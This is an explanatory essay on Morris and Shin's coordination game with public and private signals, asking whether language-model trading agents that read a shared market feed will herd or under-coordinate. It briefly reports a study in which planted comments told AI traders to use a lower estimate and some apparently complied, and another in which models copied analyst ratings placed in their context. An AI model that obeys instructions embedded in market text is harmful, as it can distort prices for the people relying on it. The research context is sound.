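# Public and Private Signals in Coordination Games, and Whether Language-Model Agents Reading the Same Feed Will Herd or Fail to Coordinate

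## Private signals, public signals and the question about language models

In economics, a coordination game with private and public signals models people who want to get an unknown fact right and also to act much like everyone else. They learn about the fact from private signals, which only one person sees, and public signals, which everyone sees. Economists use such models to study investors and the effect of central-bank announcements. The standard version comes from Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). The same questions now arise for agents that run on large language models, because many of them may read the same news source before they trade or buy.

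Suppose forty manufacturers each hand their copper buying to such an agent. Each agent sees its own employer's order book, warehouse stock and supplier quotes, and every morning all forty read the same market summary. Each agent has to bid a price. The right bid depends on how scarce copper is this quarter, which nobody knows, and on what the other thirty-nine bid, since an agent that bids well below them gets no copper and one that bids well above them overpays.

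Morris and Shin showed that rational agents in this position rely on the shared summary more than its accuracy warrants. A recent experiment seems to point the other way. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, found that language models forecasting a household's income or a firm's profit put more weight on news about that household or firm than on news about the whole economy. But each model made its forecast alone, with no other agents to match, so the result doesn't establish that language-model agents will each follow their own data and fail to coordinate rather than herd. That may still happen in some settings. People also use "herding" to mean several quite different things.

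Few financial firms yet give agents as much freedom as the copper buyers have. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarizes a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. About 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research. Seers (2026) reported from the same speech that agents in commerce typically recommend products. Breeden expects that trading firms' caution could change quickly, and worries, as in the copper case, that agents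 responding alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

### The state, the signals and their precision

Agents try to match an unknown quantity called the *state*, written θ. For the copper buyers, it is the price that the quarter's true scarcity would justify. A *private signal*, x, is a noisy reading of the state that only one agent sees. A *public signal*, y, is a noisy reading that all agents see and know the others see. In Morris and Shin's model, each signal equals the state plus a random error that averages zero, and the agents' private errors are independent of one another. That independence may not hold when all the agents run on the same language model.

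The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise, so a higher number means a more accurate signal. Morris and Shin write α for the precision of the public signal and β for that of the private one. When a signal is an average of random draws, its precision is proportional to the number of draws. In the simulated prediction market of *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each received a private signal, which was the number of successes in 200 random yes-or-no draws. A signal based on 600 draws would be three times as precise.

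An agent that only wants the best estimate of the state should weight each signal by its share of the total precision:

best estimate of θ = (αy + βx) / (α + β)

Suppose a buyer estimates a price of 98 from their own data and 104 from the market summary. If the two estimates are equally precise, each gets a weight of one half and the combined estimate is 101. If the summary is three times as precise, it gets a weight of three quarters and the combined estimate is 102.5. For draws instead of prices, this weighting amounts to pooling the 600 and the 200 and taking the success rate across all 800.

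The *private weight*, κ, is the share of an agent's action that is based on its private signal; the remaining 1 − κ is based on the public one. The variance of the resulting estimate is κ²/β + (1 − κ)²/α, which is smallest when κ equals the *Bayesian weight*, β/(α + β). With α = 3 and β = 1, the Bayesian weight is one quarter and gives a variance of 0.25. An agent that weights the two signals equally gets a variance of 0.33, the same as if it ignored its private signal.

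The formula holds for an agent that starts with no opinion about the state. An agent with a prior expectation would treat it as a third reading with its own precision. In either case, whether the private weight is too large depends on the precisions. A κ of 0.6 is too high if the public signal is more precise than the private one, and too low if the private signal is twice as precise as the public one. Wang and Liu did not state the precisions in their prompts.

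### Wanting to match and wanting to differ

The copper buyers also care about one another's bids. The *coordination motive*, r, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight an agent puts on matching the others rather than the state. In Morris and Shin's model the best action for an agent is

action = (1 − r) × (its estimate of the state) + r × (its estimate of the others' average action)

A buyer with r = 0.5 that estimates the state to be 101 and expects the others to bid 103 on average will bid 102. With r = 0, it ignores the bids it expects from others and bids 101.

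Economists call a game one of *strategic complements* when an agent gains by acting like the others. The copper market as described here and the stag hunt are both examples. In the stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all go after the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. In a game of *strategic substitutes*, an agent gains by acting differently. In the minority game, for example, players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) has language models play this game to test whether the strongest models lose their advantage over weaker ones when too many strong models play. Since r lies between 0 and 1, Morris and Shin's model covers only complements. In a game of substitutes, agents who act differently from one another may be responding correctly to the payoffs, so it would be wrong to call their behavior a "failure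 to coordinate".

### What "herding" can mean

In the strictest sense, herding means copying others. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) count an investor as herding if learning what others have decided reverses the decision she would otherwise have made. They imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 privately think an emerging market is worth entering and 80 do not. If the investors pooled their views, they would stay out. But they decide one after another, and if the first few are among the 20 optimists, some pessimists treat those decisions as evidence and enter too, which persuades more to follow. Economists call this an *information cascade* when each agent in the run ignores its own signal and copies those before it.

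People also say "herding" when agents rely on a common source. For example, when interest rates rise and stocks become less attractive, many investors may sell at once without copying one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient. That view is a little too favorable. It fits if investors give the common source the weight its precision deserves, but Morris and Shin show that investors who want to match one another give it more. Copying and reacting to a common source also look much the same from the outside. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) noted that empirical work had long looked for clusters of trades and interpreted them as herding, with no way to separate copying from a common reaction to public announcements.

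Agents can also move together without copying each other or sharing a source, because they independently make the same error. Forty copper agents that run on one model might all mistake a seasonal dip in their own employers' orders for a slump. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for something similar. They had seven language models respond separately to 64 trading scenarios, then removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remainder was still correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. However many such models were averaged, a variance of about 0.010 would remain, roughly half that of a single model. But all seven models saw the same scenarios, including the same analyst views, so this figure reflects the shared text as well as shared habits of reading.

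One way to tell these cases apart is by what would stop the agents from moving together. Hiding earlier agents' choices stops the copying, and withdrawing the market summary removes the influence of a common source. If forty agents misread their own data in the same way, neither change helps, and the group needs agents whose errors differ.

Separating these meanings makes some of the evidence look less contradictory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, reports mixed findings on herding. In Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Another study found that models copy analyst ratings placed in their context. The first finding is about following other traders and the second is about relying on supplied text. A model could easily rely on the text without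 following other traders. According to the survey, no one has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

### Under-coordinated and wrong together

A group is *under-coordinated* when its actions are more dispersed than would be best given the payoffs. These actions need not be scattered evenly around the truth, so their errors may not cancel out.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the market summary gives it as 110. Three buyers have private readings of 92, 100 and 108, which are right on average. Each gives half its weight to the summary, so they bid 101, 105 and 109. Suppose also that their payoffs reward matching strongly enough that the best weight on the summary, judged before anyone knew the size of its error, was three quarters. That weight would have produced bids of 105.5, 107.5 and 109.5, which are half as far apart, so the three buyers are under-coordinated. Their actual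 bids are also all too high, by an average of 5, because each includes half of the summary's error.

Dispersion is how far agents are from one another, and common error is how far their average is from the state. Putting more weight on private signals usually increases dispersion and reduces the part of the common error that comes from the feed. In this example, the better-coordinated group would also have been further from the state, with an average error of 7.5. An observer who saw only that the bids were all too high might call the result herding, while one who saw only how far apart they were might call it a failure to coordinate.

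Ross and colleagues show how large the common error can get. In their simulated market, language-model traders saw a noisy signal of an asset's fair value and eight comments, which were the same for every trader in every round. When the comments were generic and pointed in no consistent direction, prices followed the true value more closely than in a market of random traders alone. When all eight claimed the signal was 25–30% too high, the average gap between price and true value grew with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times the gap in the random market. The false comments also instructed the traders to use the lower estimate, so some of the effect may come from traders following instructions rather than judging evidence. Ross and colleagues measured how far prices were from the true value and how much they fluctuated, but not whether the traders were closer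 together or further apart than their payoffs called for, so the market could also have been under-coordinated.

### How a feed reaches an agent, and when it is public

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, reads its reply, and carries out any action the reply specifies, such as placing an order. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes such agents as gathering private information, reasoning from their prompts, acting through external tools and then evaluating the results.

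A market summary can reach the model in several ways. The operator can paste it into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The software can search a store of documents and add the passages that best fit the task, which engineers call retrieval. The model can also make a tool call, a written request for data that the software runs, returning the result as more text. Pasting gives all forty copper buyers the same words. With retrieval, two buyers may get different passages of one report, and with tool calls, a buyer that never makes the call never sees the report.

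Even a summary pasted into every prompt falls short of a public signal as Morris and Shin define it. Their signal y is public because its actual value is *common knowledge*. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual definition, that all agents know a fact, know that the others know it, and so on without end. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) uses "shared knowledge" for the weaker condition in which each individual has the same knowledge as the others. A *shared feed*, one source of aggregate information that many agents read, guarantees at most the weaker condition. An agent may read a paragraph about copper without learning that thirty-nine other agents are reading it too.

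The extra influence of a public signal comes entirely from what the agent believes about other readers. The buyer in the earlier example has its own data pointing to 98 and a summary pointing to 104. The two are equally precise, so its best estimate of the state is 101. If it believes the other buyers have only their own data, it expects their average bid to equal the state. Matching the state and matching the others then both call for a bid of 101, however strong its coordination motive. If it knows the others have read the same summary, it expects their average bid to be above 101, and its wish to match them raises its own bid.

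An agent may infer that others read a well-known index, or an operator can tell it that they do and that they have been told the same. Experimenters do not always separate these two conditions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* treats the rules of its market as common knowledge because all ten agents received identical information about them. Identical prompts give every agent the same facts, but for the rules to be common knowledge, each agent must also learn that the prompts are identical.

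Language models can coordinate poorly without an open channel. In the stag hunts of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a mixed group of models never cooperated without messages. Models from the same family cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them, and the word "stag" appeared in 73% of messages during cooperative rounds. The messages both announced a plan and let every agent know that the others had seen it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of making it public.

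## Why rational agents lean on the public signal

The copper buyer with readings of 98 and 104 will bid more than its best estimate of 101 once it knows the others have read the same summary. How much more depends on the others' bids, which depend on what they expect everyone else to bid. Morris and Shin solved this circular problem exactly.

### The payoff

Their model has a very large population of agents who all act at the same time. Agent i chooses a number aᵢ, such as a bid, and receives

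payoff = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

The first term rewards accuracy, since an agent loses more the further its action is from the state. In the second term, Lᵢ is the average squared distance between agent i's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across the population. An agent gains from this term if it is closer to the crowd than average. Because the term compares each agent with the average, the gains and losses sum to zero. This matters for the group's welfare but doesn't change what any agent chooses, because one agent in a very large population cannot change L̄.

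Economists call the second term the "beauty contest" term, after a passage in Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) quotes the passage at length. Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choice comes closest to the average preference. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and tries to predict what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

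Setting the derivative of the expected payoff to zero gives the rule for the best action stated earlier, which economists call the agent's *best response*:

aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[ā]

Here ā is the average action, and Eᵢ is agent i's expectation given the signals it has seen. If every agent knew the state, they would all choose it and satisfy both motives. If they had only the public signal, they would all choose y, whatever r is. The two motives conflict only when agents also have private signals, because an agent's best estimate of the state then differs from its best prediction of what others will do.

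The coordination motive can arise without a taste for conformity. Morris and Shin derive the same best response from an older model of an economy of separate islands, each with its own price. Supply on an island rises with the gap between the local price and the expected average price, at a rate b. Demand falls as the local price rises above the expected money supply, at a rate c. Setting supply equal to demand gives the equation above, with r = b/(b + c), even though nobody on the islands wants to match anyone else.

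### Solving for the private weight

Suppose every other agent puts a weight κ on its private signal, so that agent j chooses κxⱼ + (1 − κ)y. Private errors cancel out across a large population, which makes the average action κθ + (1 − κ)y. Agent i knows y but has to estimate θ, so it expects

Eᵢ[ā] = κEᵢ[θ] + (1 − κ)y

Substituting this into the best response and collecting terms gives

aᵢ = (1 − r + rκ)Eᵢ[θ] + r(1 − κ)y

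The private signal enters only through Eᵢ[θ], where it has the Bayesian weight β/(α + β). Agent i's own private weight is therefore (1 − r + rκ)β/(α + β). In equilibrium all agents use the same weight and none wants to change it, so this expression must equal κ. Solving for κ gives

κ = β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

This method, called matching coefficients, finds an equilibrium in which each agent's action is a weighted average of the two signals. Morris and Shin prove separately that there is no other equilibrium. Agents in this model therefore don't have to guess which equilibrium the others will play, unlike hunters in the stag hunt, who might all go after the stag or all leave it alone.

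The baseline case has α = β = 1 and r = 0.5. Only the ratio of the precisions matters, so any two equally accurate signals would give the same weights. The private weight is 1/3, compared with a Bayesian weight of 1/2, so the copper buyer bids a third of 98 plus two thirds of 104, which is 102. The buyer expects the others' private readings to average 101, its own best estimate of the state, so it expects their bids to average a third of 101 plus two thirds of 104, which is 103. With r = 0.5, its best response is halfway between 101 and 103, which is again 102.

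The private weight falls as the coordination motive rises, whatever the precisions:

| Coordination motive r | κ, equally precise signals | Bid in the copper example | κ, public signal three times as precise | κ, private signal three times as precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 101.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 101.4 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 102.0 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 102.8 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
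| 0.9 | 0.09 | 103.5 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The last column shows that an agent can put most of its weight on its private signal and still give the public signal more weight than the signals' precision alone would justify. With r = 0.5 and a private signal three times as precise as the public one, the private weight is 0.60. It would be 0.75 if the agent cared only about accuracy.

It is also possible to isolate the extra pull of the public signal. In equilibrium the agent's action equals its best estimate of the state plus a fraction of the gap between the two signals:

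aᵢ = Eᵢ[θ] + (y − xᵢ) × αβr / ((α + β)(α + β(1 − r)))

In the baseline the fraction is one sixth, so the bid rises by a sixth of the gap between 98 and 104, from 101 to 102. The fraction is small when one signal is far more precise than the other, because the agent relies almost entirely on the better signal anyway.

*A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests* (Huo and Pedroni, 2020) shows that an agent in equilibrium uses the same weights as a lone forecaster who cares only about the state but whose private signal has its precision multiplied by 1 − r. In the baseline, the copper buyer treats its own data as if they were half as precise as they are, so it would count a sample of 200 draws as 100. Huo and Pedroni prove that this equivalence holds for a wide class of models, including ones in which the state changes over time and signals accumulate, though it can fail when payoffs depend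 on what others did in the past or will do in the future.

This equivalence makes it hard to infer an agent's motives from its behavior. A private weight of 1/3 fits an agent with r = 0.5 and two equally precise signals, but also an agent that has no interest in matching and whose private signal is half as precise as the public one. Huo and Pedroni point out that data on the group's average action over time cannot separate the two cases. Data on individuals can help, because noisier private signals produce more dispersed actions.

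### Why this is not a mistake

The buyer who bids 102 has correctly inferred from both signals that 101 is the best estimate of the state. It bids higher because its payoff is greater when its bid is close to the others' bids. Morris and Shin describe their agents as overreacting to public information, which can wrongly suggest that the agents misread the signals.

Suppose the agent bid 101 while everyone else followed the equilibrium. Its expected squared distance from the state would fall by 1, which raises its payoff by 0.5 after multiplying by 1 − r. But it expects the average bid to be 103, so its expected squared distance from the others would rise by 3, which lowers its payoff by 1.5 after multiplying by r. Its payoff would fall by 1 overall. Morris and Shin stress that their result requires no irrationality or wishful thinking, and this calculation shows why an agent that understood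 everything would still lean on the public signal.

Even so, if the summary is too high by 3, the average bid is too high by 2, whereas it would be too high by only 1.5 if every buyer bid its best estimate. Whether the extra error is wasteful depends on how much the group gains from acting alike.

### Guesses about guesses

Rational agents give the public signal extra weight because it helps them predict what others believe. We can see how by following the baseline buyer's reasoning about estimates of the state one step at a time, leaving bids aside for now.

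The buyer's own estimate is 101. It knows that every other buyer has also averaged a private reading with the public 104. It cannot see those private readings, but it expects them to average 101. It therefore expects the others' estimates to average 102.5, halfway between 101 and 104, which is closer to the public signal than its own estimate is.

The buyer now considers what the others expect the average estimate to be. Each of them reasons the same way, putting three quarters of the weight on 104 and one quarter on their private reading. The buyer expects those readings to average 101, so it guesses that the others' guesses average 103.25. The next step gives 103.625, and further steps approach 104.

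Economists call these *higher-order expectations*: expectations about other people's expectations. Morris and Shin prove a lemma that gives them at every step. Write μ for the Bayesian weight, and let k be the number of steps beyond the agent's own estimate. Agent i's expectation at step k is

(1 − μᵏ⁺¹)y + μᵏ⁺¹xᵢ

With μ = 1/2, the weight on the private signal is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at successive steps. Allen and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each step as a move in a random process with two positions, the state and the public signal y. Some of the weight on the state moves to y at every step, because nobody knows the state and everyone relies partly on y to estimate it. None of the weight moves back, because everyone knows y and knows that the others know it.

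The equilibrium action is a weighted sum of these expectations. The agent's own estimate gets a weight of 1 − r, its guess of the average estimate gets (1 − r)r, the next gets (1 − r)r², and so on. In the baseline, the expectations 101, 102.5, 103.25 and so on get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum is 102, the same bid as before. A higher r shifts weight to the later expectations, which lie closer to the public signal.

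The pull toward public information doesn't depend on normally distributed errors, which make the algebra easy. The *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (Morris and Shin, 2002) works through a case with two agents, where the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each signal is either right or wrong. If every signal is right three times out of four and the public signal is 1, an agent that cares only about accuracy chooses 0.9 when its private signal agrees and 0.5 when it disagrees. With r = 0.5, the appendix's formulas give 0.83 and 0.61, so the private signal makes about half as much difference. As r approaches 1, both actions approach 0.75, which is what the public signal alone would justify.

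*Notes on Iterated Expectations* (Morris, 2002) summarizes a more general result from the economist Dov Samet. If two people share a common prior, then the first person's expectation of the second's expectation of the first's expectation, and so on, converges to the expectation given only public information. Allen and colleagues add that for some distributions a single step can move away from the public signal, even though the sequence still converges.

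The common prior also matters. In *Higher-Order Expectations*, Golub and Morris (2017) study agents who may start with different priors and who care more about matching some agents than others. As the motive to coordinate comes to dominate, the action they settle on can depend on whose views the group pays most attention to, directly or through others. In that case, shared information alone is not enough to predict their action.

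### What the result requires

Agents must know that others have the public signal. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, change the model so that only a share P of the agents receive it. Those who do receive it know this share, and they use a private weight of

κ = β(1 − rP) / (α + β(1 − rP))

When P = 1, this is Morris and Shin's formula, and as P approaches 0 it becomes the Bayesian weight. Because r and P appear only as a product, halving the readership changes a reader's weights as much as halving the coordination motive. If the copper buyer knew that only half the market had seen the summary, it would put a weight of 0.43 on its private signal and bid about 101.4. If it knew that only a tenth of the market had seen the summary, it would bid about 101.1.

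Agents must also expect others to interpret the signal the same way. *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2011) compares making an announcement to only some agents with making it to everyone in ambiguous terms, so that each agent interprets it with a personal error. Forty buyers who take different numbers from the same paragraph about copper are in the second situation. The paper shows that either method can reduce agents' reaction to the announcement by the same amount, and in its laboratory experiment both reduced overreaction about as much as the theory predicts. Even with a fully public signal, though, subjects overreacted less than they would in equilibrium, which earlier work attributes to people reasoning only a few steps ahead.

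The model assumes common knowledge, and some games are very sensitive to a break in the chain of knowing that others know. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) describes Rubinstein's email game, in which two agents must choose between a safe action and a risky one that pays off only if conditions are right and both choose it. One agent learns the conditions, and if they are right, its computer emails the other agent's computer. The computers then confirm receipt, confirm the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. In the equilibrium Liang analyzes, both agents choose the safe action no matter how many messages get through, because doubt at one step makes the risky action unattractive at the next.

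The copper buyers can tolerate more uncertainty about one another's beliefs, because they can adjust their bids by small amounts and each further step of reasoning counts for less. In the baseline, the first four expectations carry 15/16 of the total weight, so a buyer that was sure of only the first few steps would bid almost the same as one that was sure of them all. Huo and Pedroni also note that beliefs of sufficiently high order have a vanishing effect in models of this kind. In practice, it may be enough for each buyer to know that the others have read the summary and that they know their rivals have read it too.

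Agents give the public signal more than its Bayesian weight only if they want to match others, or at least have a reason to predict them. When r = 0, the formula gives the Bayesian weight, and if agents gain by acting differently from others, they lean toward their private signals instead. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), which lets each agent care about different neighbors to different degrees, shows that an agent responds more to the public signal when its own coordination motive is stronger, and also when its neighbors' motives are. A copper buyer with r = 0.5 would bid 101.75 if all the others cared only about accuracy, 102 if they also had r = 0.5, and about 102.4 if they had r = 0.9.

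Traders in a market can have reason to predict one another even when their payoffs don't directly reward matching. Allen and colleagues consider traders who each hold an asset briefly and then sell it to the next group, so they care more about tomorrow's price than about the asset's final value. In the simplest version, where traders learn nothing new between dates, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which is itself an average expectation. Each extra trading date before the asset pays out moves today's price closer to the public signal. Suppose the asset is worth 100, the public signal is 104, and each private signal is as precise as the public one. The price is 102 one date before the asset pays out and 103.5 three dates before, although the traders' average estimate of the asset's value is 102 throughout.

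Finally, agents must reason about what others know. Suppose the buyer wants to match the others but assumes that their average bid will equal its own estimate of the state. It then expects 101, bids 101, and gives the public signal no extra weight, however large its r, as if it had no coordination motive. Morris and Shin trace the extra weight to a difference that this buyer overlooks. A single person's expectation of their own later expectation is their present expectation, but a group's average expectation of its average expectation generally differs from its average expectation.

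### How this differs from an information cascade

Agents make too little use of their private information in this model, as they do in an information cascade. Morris and Shin call the two lines of research complementary, since in both, noisy public information leads to the loss of useful private information, but they say the mechanisms are very different.

Agents in a cascade treat earlier choices as evidence and need not care about matching anyone. Morris and Shin's agents don't see one another's choices, and they lean on the public signal because they want to choose actions close to the others'. If the copper buyers stopped caring about one another's bids, they would therefore return to their Bayesian weights.

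Another difference is that choices made in a cascade reveal nothing about the agents' private signals, whereas agents in Morris and Shin's model still put some weight on theirs as long as r is below 1. Anyone who knew the baseline weights and saw a bid of 102 alongside a summary of 104 could work out that the buyer's own data pointed to 98. With enough bids, they could average out the private errors and recover the state.

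## When heavy use of the public signal is wasteful and when it is efficient

The copper buyer that bids 102 instead of 101 does the best it can for its own employer. The forty employers as a group might want all their buyers to bid differently, depending on how much the group loses when bids are wrong and how much when bids are far apart. With the baseline signals and coordination motive, the best weight on the private signal for the group can be a quarter, a third, a half or nearly one.

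### Dispersion and common error

Suppose every agent chooses κxᵢ + (1 − κ)y. Agent i's action then misses the state by κ times its private error plus 1 − κ times the public error. In a very large population the private errors average out to zero, so the average action misses the state by 1 − κ times the public error. The expected square of that miss is

common error = (1 − κ)²/α

Each agent's distance from the average action is κ times its private error, and the expected square of that distance is

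dispersion = κ²/β

An individual agent's expected squared error is the sum of the dispersion and the common error. In the baseline, where α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, the equilibrium weight of 1/3 on the private signal gives a dispersion of 0.11 and a common error of 0.44. The Bayesian weight of 1/2 gives 0.25 for each.

### Four goals and four best weights

Let A be the cost to the group of a unit of common error and B the cost of a unit of dispersion. The group's loss is A(1 − κ)²/α + Bκ²/β, which is smallest when

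κ = Aβ / (Aβ + Bα)

Morris and Shin judge the group only by how close individual actions are to the state, because the matching term sums to zero across the group. Common error and dispersion then count equally, so A = B and the best κ in the baseline is 1/2. Agents in equilibrium have an expected squared error of 0.56 instead of 0.50, so trying to match one another makes them about 11% less accurate with no benefit to the group.

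Now suppose that distance from the average bid causes a real loss, perhaps because each employer pays for extra paperwork when its bid is unusual. An agent's loss is (1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² + r(aᵢ − ā)², which makes A = 1 − r and B = 1. The best κ is 1/3, the same as the equilibrium weight. Each agent bears the full loss from its own distance from the average. When it changes its bid, it also shifts the average slightly, but this moves the average closer to some agents' bids and further from others', and the two effects cancel.

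The answer changes again if every pair of employers loses money when their bids differ, say because they trade copper with each other and have to reconcile their prices. The expected squared gap between two agents' bids is twice the dispersion, so A = 1 − r and B = 1 + r, and the best κ is 1/4. In equilibrium, the agents rely too little on the public signal, because an agent that moves its bid closer to another's saves money for both employers but counts only its own employer's saving.

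Someone outside the group may care only about the average action. A metals exchange, for example, may want the average bid to reflect the true scarcity of copper, however far apart the individual bids are. Morris and Shin consider a central bank with this kind of goal and derive a best weight on the private signal of nβ/(α + nβ) for n agents. For forty buyers in the baseline, that weight is 40/41, and the expected squared error of the average bid would be 0.024, compared with 0.45 in equilibrium.

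| What the group or observer wants to keep small | Best κ | Bid with readings of 98 and 104 | Equilibrium κ of 1/3 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual errors | 1/2 | 101.0 | too low |
| Individual errors and distance from the average | 1/3 | 102.0 | right |
| Individual errors and distance between pairs | 1/4 | 102.5 | too high |
| Error of the average of forty bids | 40/41 | 98.1 | far too low |

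The payoffs in the first three rows all give agents the same best response. An observer who knew the signals' precisions and saw every bid could therefore work out κ but still not know whether it was too high or too low for the group. The last row also depends heavily on the agents' private errors being independent, which is why Morris and Shin call their example simplistic.

### When a better public signal makes agents less accurate

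Morris and Shin's best-known result concerns individual accuracy. Putting the equilibrium weight into the sum of dispersion and common error gives

expected squared error = (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

More precise private signals always reduce this error. A more precise public signal increases it when

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β

When r = 0.75 and β = 1, agents with no public signal follow their own data and have an expected squared error of 1. Suppose they also receive a poor market summary with α = 1/8. Accuracy alone would justify giving the summary a weight of one ninth, but in equilibrium they give it one third. Dispersion falls to 0.44, but common error rises from zero to 0.89, so the total is 1.33, a third higher than without the summary. The total returns to 1 when α reaches 1/2 and falls to 0.68 at α = 1.

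A more precise summary contains less noise, but agents also put more weight on it. When the summary is poor, the harm from the extra weight can exceed the benefit of less noise. Morris and Shin concluded that officials facing a well-informed private sector should not publish more unless they could be very precise.

The economist Lars Svensson (2006) objects in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con* that the condition for harm almost never holds. The factor (2r − 1)(1 − r) is positive only when r is between 1/2 and 1, and it peaks at 1/8, when r = 3/4, so the right side of the condition never exceeds β/8. Extra public precision therefore does harm only if agents care more about matching each other than about matching the state, and the variance of the public signal's noise is more than eight times that of one agent's private signal. At r = 5/8 or r = 7/8, it must be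 more than ten times as large. Svensson considers this extremely unlikely because central banks spend far more than any single trader on collecting and analyzing data.

Svensson also finds that agents are more accurate with a public signal than without one whenever α > (2r − 1)β. Since r is below 1, this condition always holds when the public signal is as precise as a private one.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted both points in their published reply. They noted that the second threshold comes close to β as r approaches 1, then considered a case where the public signal shares an error with the private ones. In their example, two agents with r = 0.5 have private readings that contain the same mistaken conventional wisdom. A central bank can publish either an independent reading or a more precise one that includes the same mistake. With one choice of numbers, the mixed reading has half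 the noise variance of the independent one, but the agents' expected squared error is 0.39 instead of 0.35. Svensson replied in a footnote that a central bank that averaged many private readings would put less of the shared mistake into its announcement. With Svensson's numbers, the expected squared error falls to 0.20.

Svensson's objection seems decisive for Morris and Shin's model and goal, but later work changes the model and reaches different answers. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the central bank act on the economy directly as well as make announcements, and find that disclosure is then always undesirable. Chan (2021), in *The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed*, assumes that only some agents have private signals, in which case the gain from a more precise public signal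 always exceeds the loss from neglected private information.

Agents may also decide how much to spend on private information, and a better public signal gives them less reason to buy their own. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) finds that public information can still do harm in this setting if agents' motive to coordinate is strong enough. But if a policymaker doesn't know how much private information costs and wants to protect against the worst case, more precise public information always helps.

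Svensson's reassurance does not apply to the average action. If forty buyers had independent private errors and no summary, their average bid would have an expected squared error of 0.025. In the baseline, adding a summary as precise as one buyer's own data raises this error to 0.45. By the same algebra that gives Svensson's second threshold, the summary would have to be more than 39 times as precise as one buyer's data to make the average bid more accurate than it was without a summary. A feed can therefore improve each buyer's bid while making the market price much less accurate.

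### Comparing the equilibrium with the efficient use of information

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, give a general method for deciding whether agents rely too much on public information. They imagine that agents agree on a rule for using signals before any arrive, and that each agent then acts only on the signals it receives. The *efficient* rule is the one that gives the highest expected total payoff. This is a fairer standard than comparing the group with someone who could see all the private signals.

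They then ask what coordination motive would lead self-interested agents to follow the efficient rule. Call it r*. In the notation used here,

r* = 1 − A/B

so r* is high when dispersion is costly compared with common error. Agents in equilibrium give the public signal too much weight if r is above r*, and too little if r is below it. In the baseline r is 0.5. The efficient value is 0 when only individual accuracy counts, 1/2 when distance from the average is costly, and 2/3 when distance between pairs is costly. For the average bid of forty buyers it is −39, which means that the buyers would have to act as if they gained a great deal from being different.

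This explains why economists using very similar models disagreed about transparency. Angeletos and Pavan consider investors whose returns rise with total investment. Each investor's coordination motive equals the strength of this spillover, a. The efficient motive is 2a, because it also counts the benefit of an investor's own investment to others, which the investor ignores. With equally precise public and private signals and a = 0.4, the private signal accounts for 0.375 of an investor's response in equilibrium, but the efficient share is about 0.17. Investors should therefore rely on public news more than they do, even though it makes total investment more volatile.

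Price-setting is similar. *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (Hellwig, 2005) studies firms that sell competing products and have different information about the economy. In its model, public announcements add some volatility but always improve welfare. Angeletos and Pavan explain that price differences caused only by noise reduce welfare in such models, which puts r* above r. So a coordination motive that comes from a market imperfection may still be too weak.

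The gap between r and r* also determines when better information can do harm, provided that agents would act efficiently if they knew the state. If r equals r*, more precise information of either kind always helps. If r is above r*, more precise public information may hurt. If r is below r*, more precise private information may hurt, because it draws agents away from a public signal that they already use too little. Angeletos and Pavan get these results by separating two effects of a public signal. It makes each agent's estimate of the state more accurate, which always helps in these cases, and it makes the agents' estimation errors more alike, which may not help.

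Morris and Shin's condition for harm can be extended to any goal with a known r*. Repeating their calculation with the costs A and B shows that a more precise public signal hurts when

α < β(1 − r) × (1 − 2(1 − r)/(1 − r*))

When r* = 0, this becomes their original condition. The right side is positive only if r* is below 2r − 1. For copper buyers with r = 0.5, that threshold is 0, so a better summary can do harm only if the group minds common error more than dispersion.

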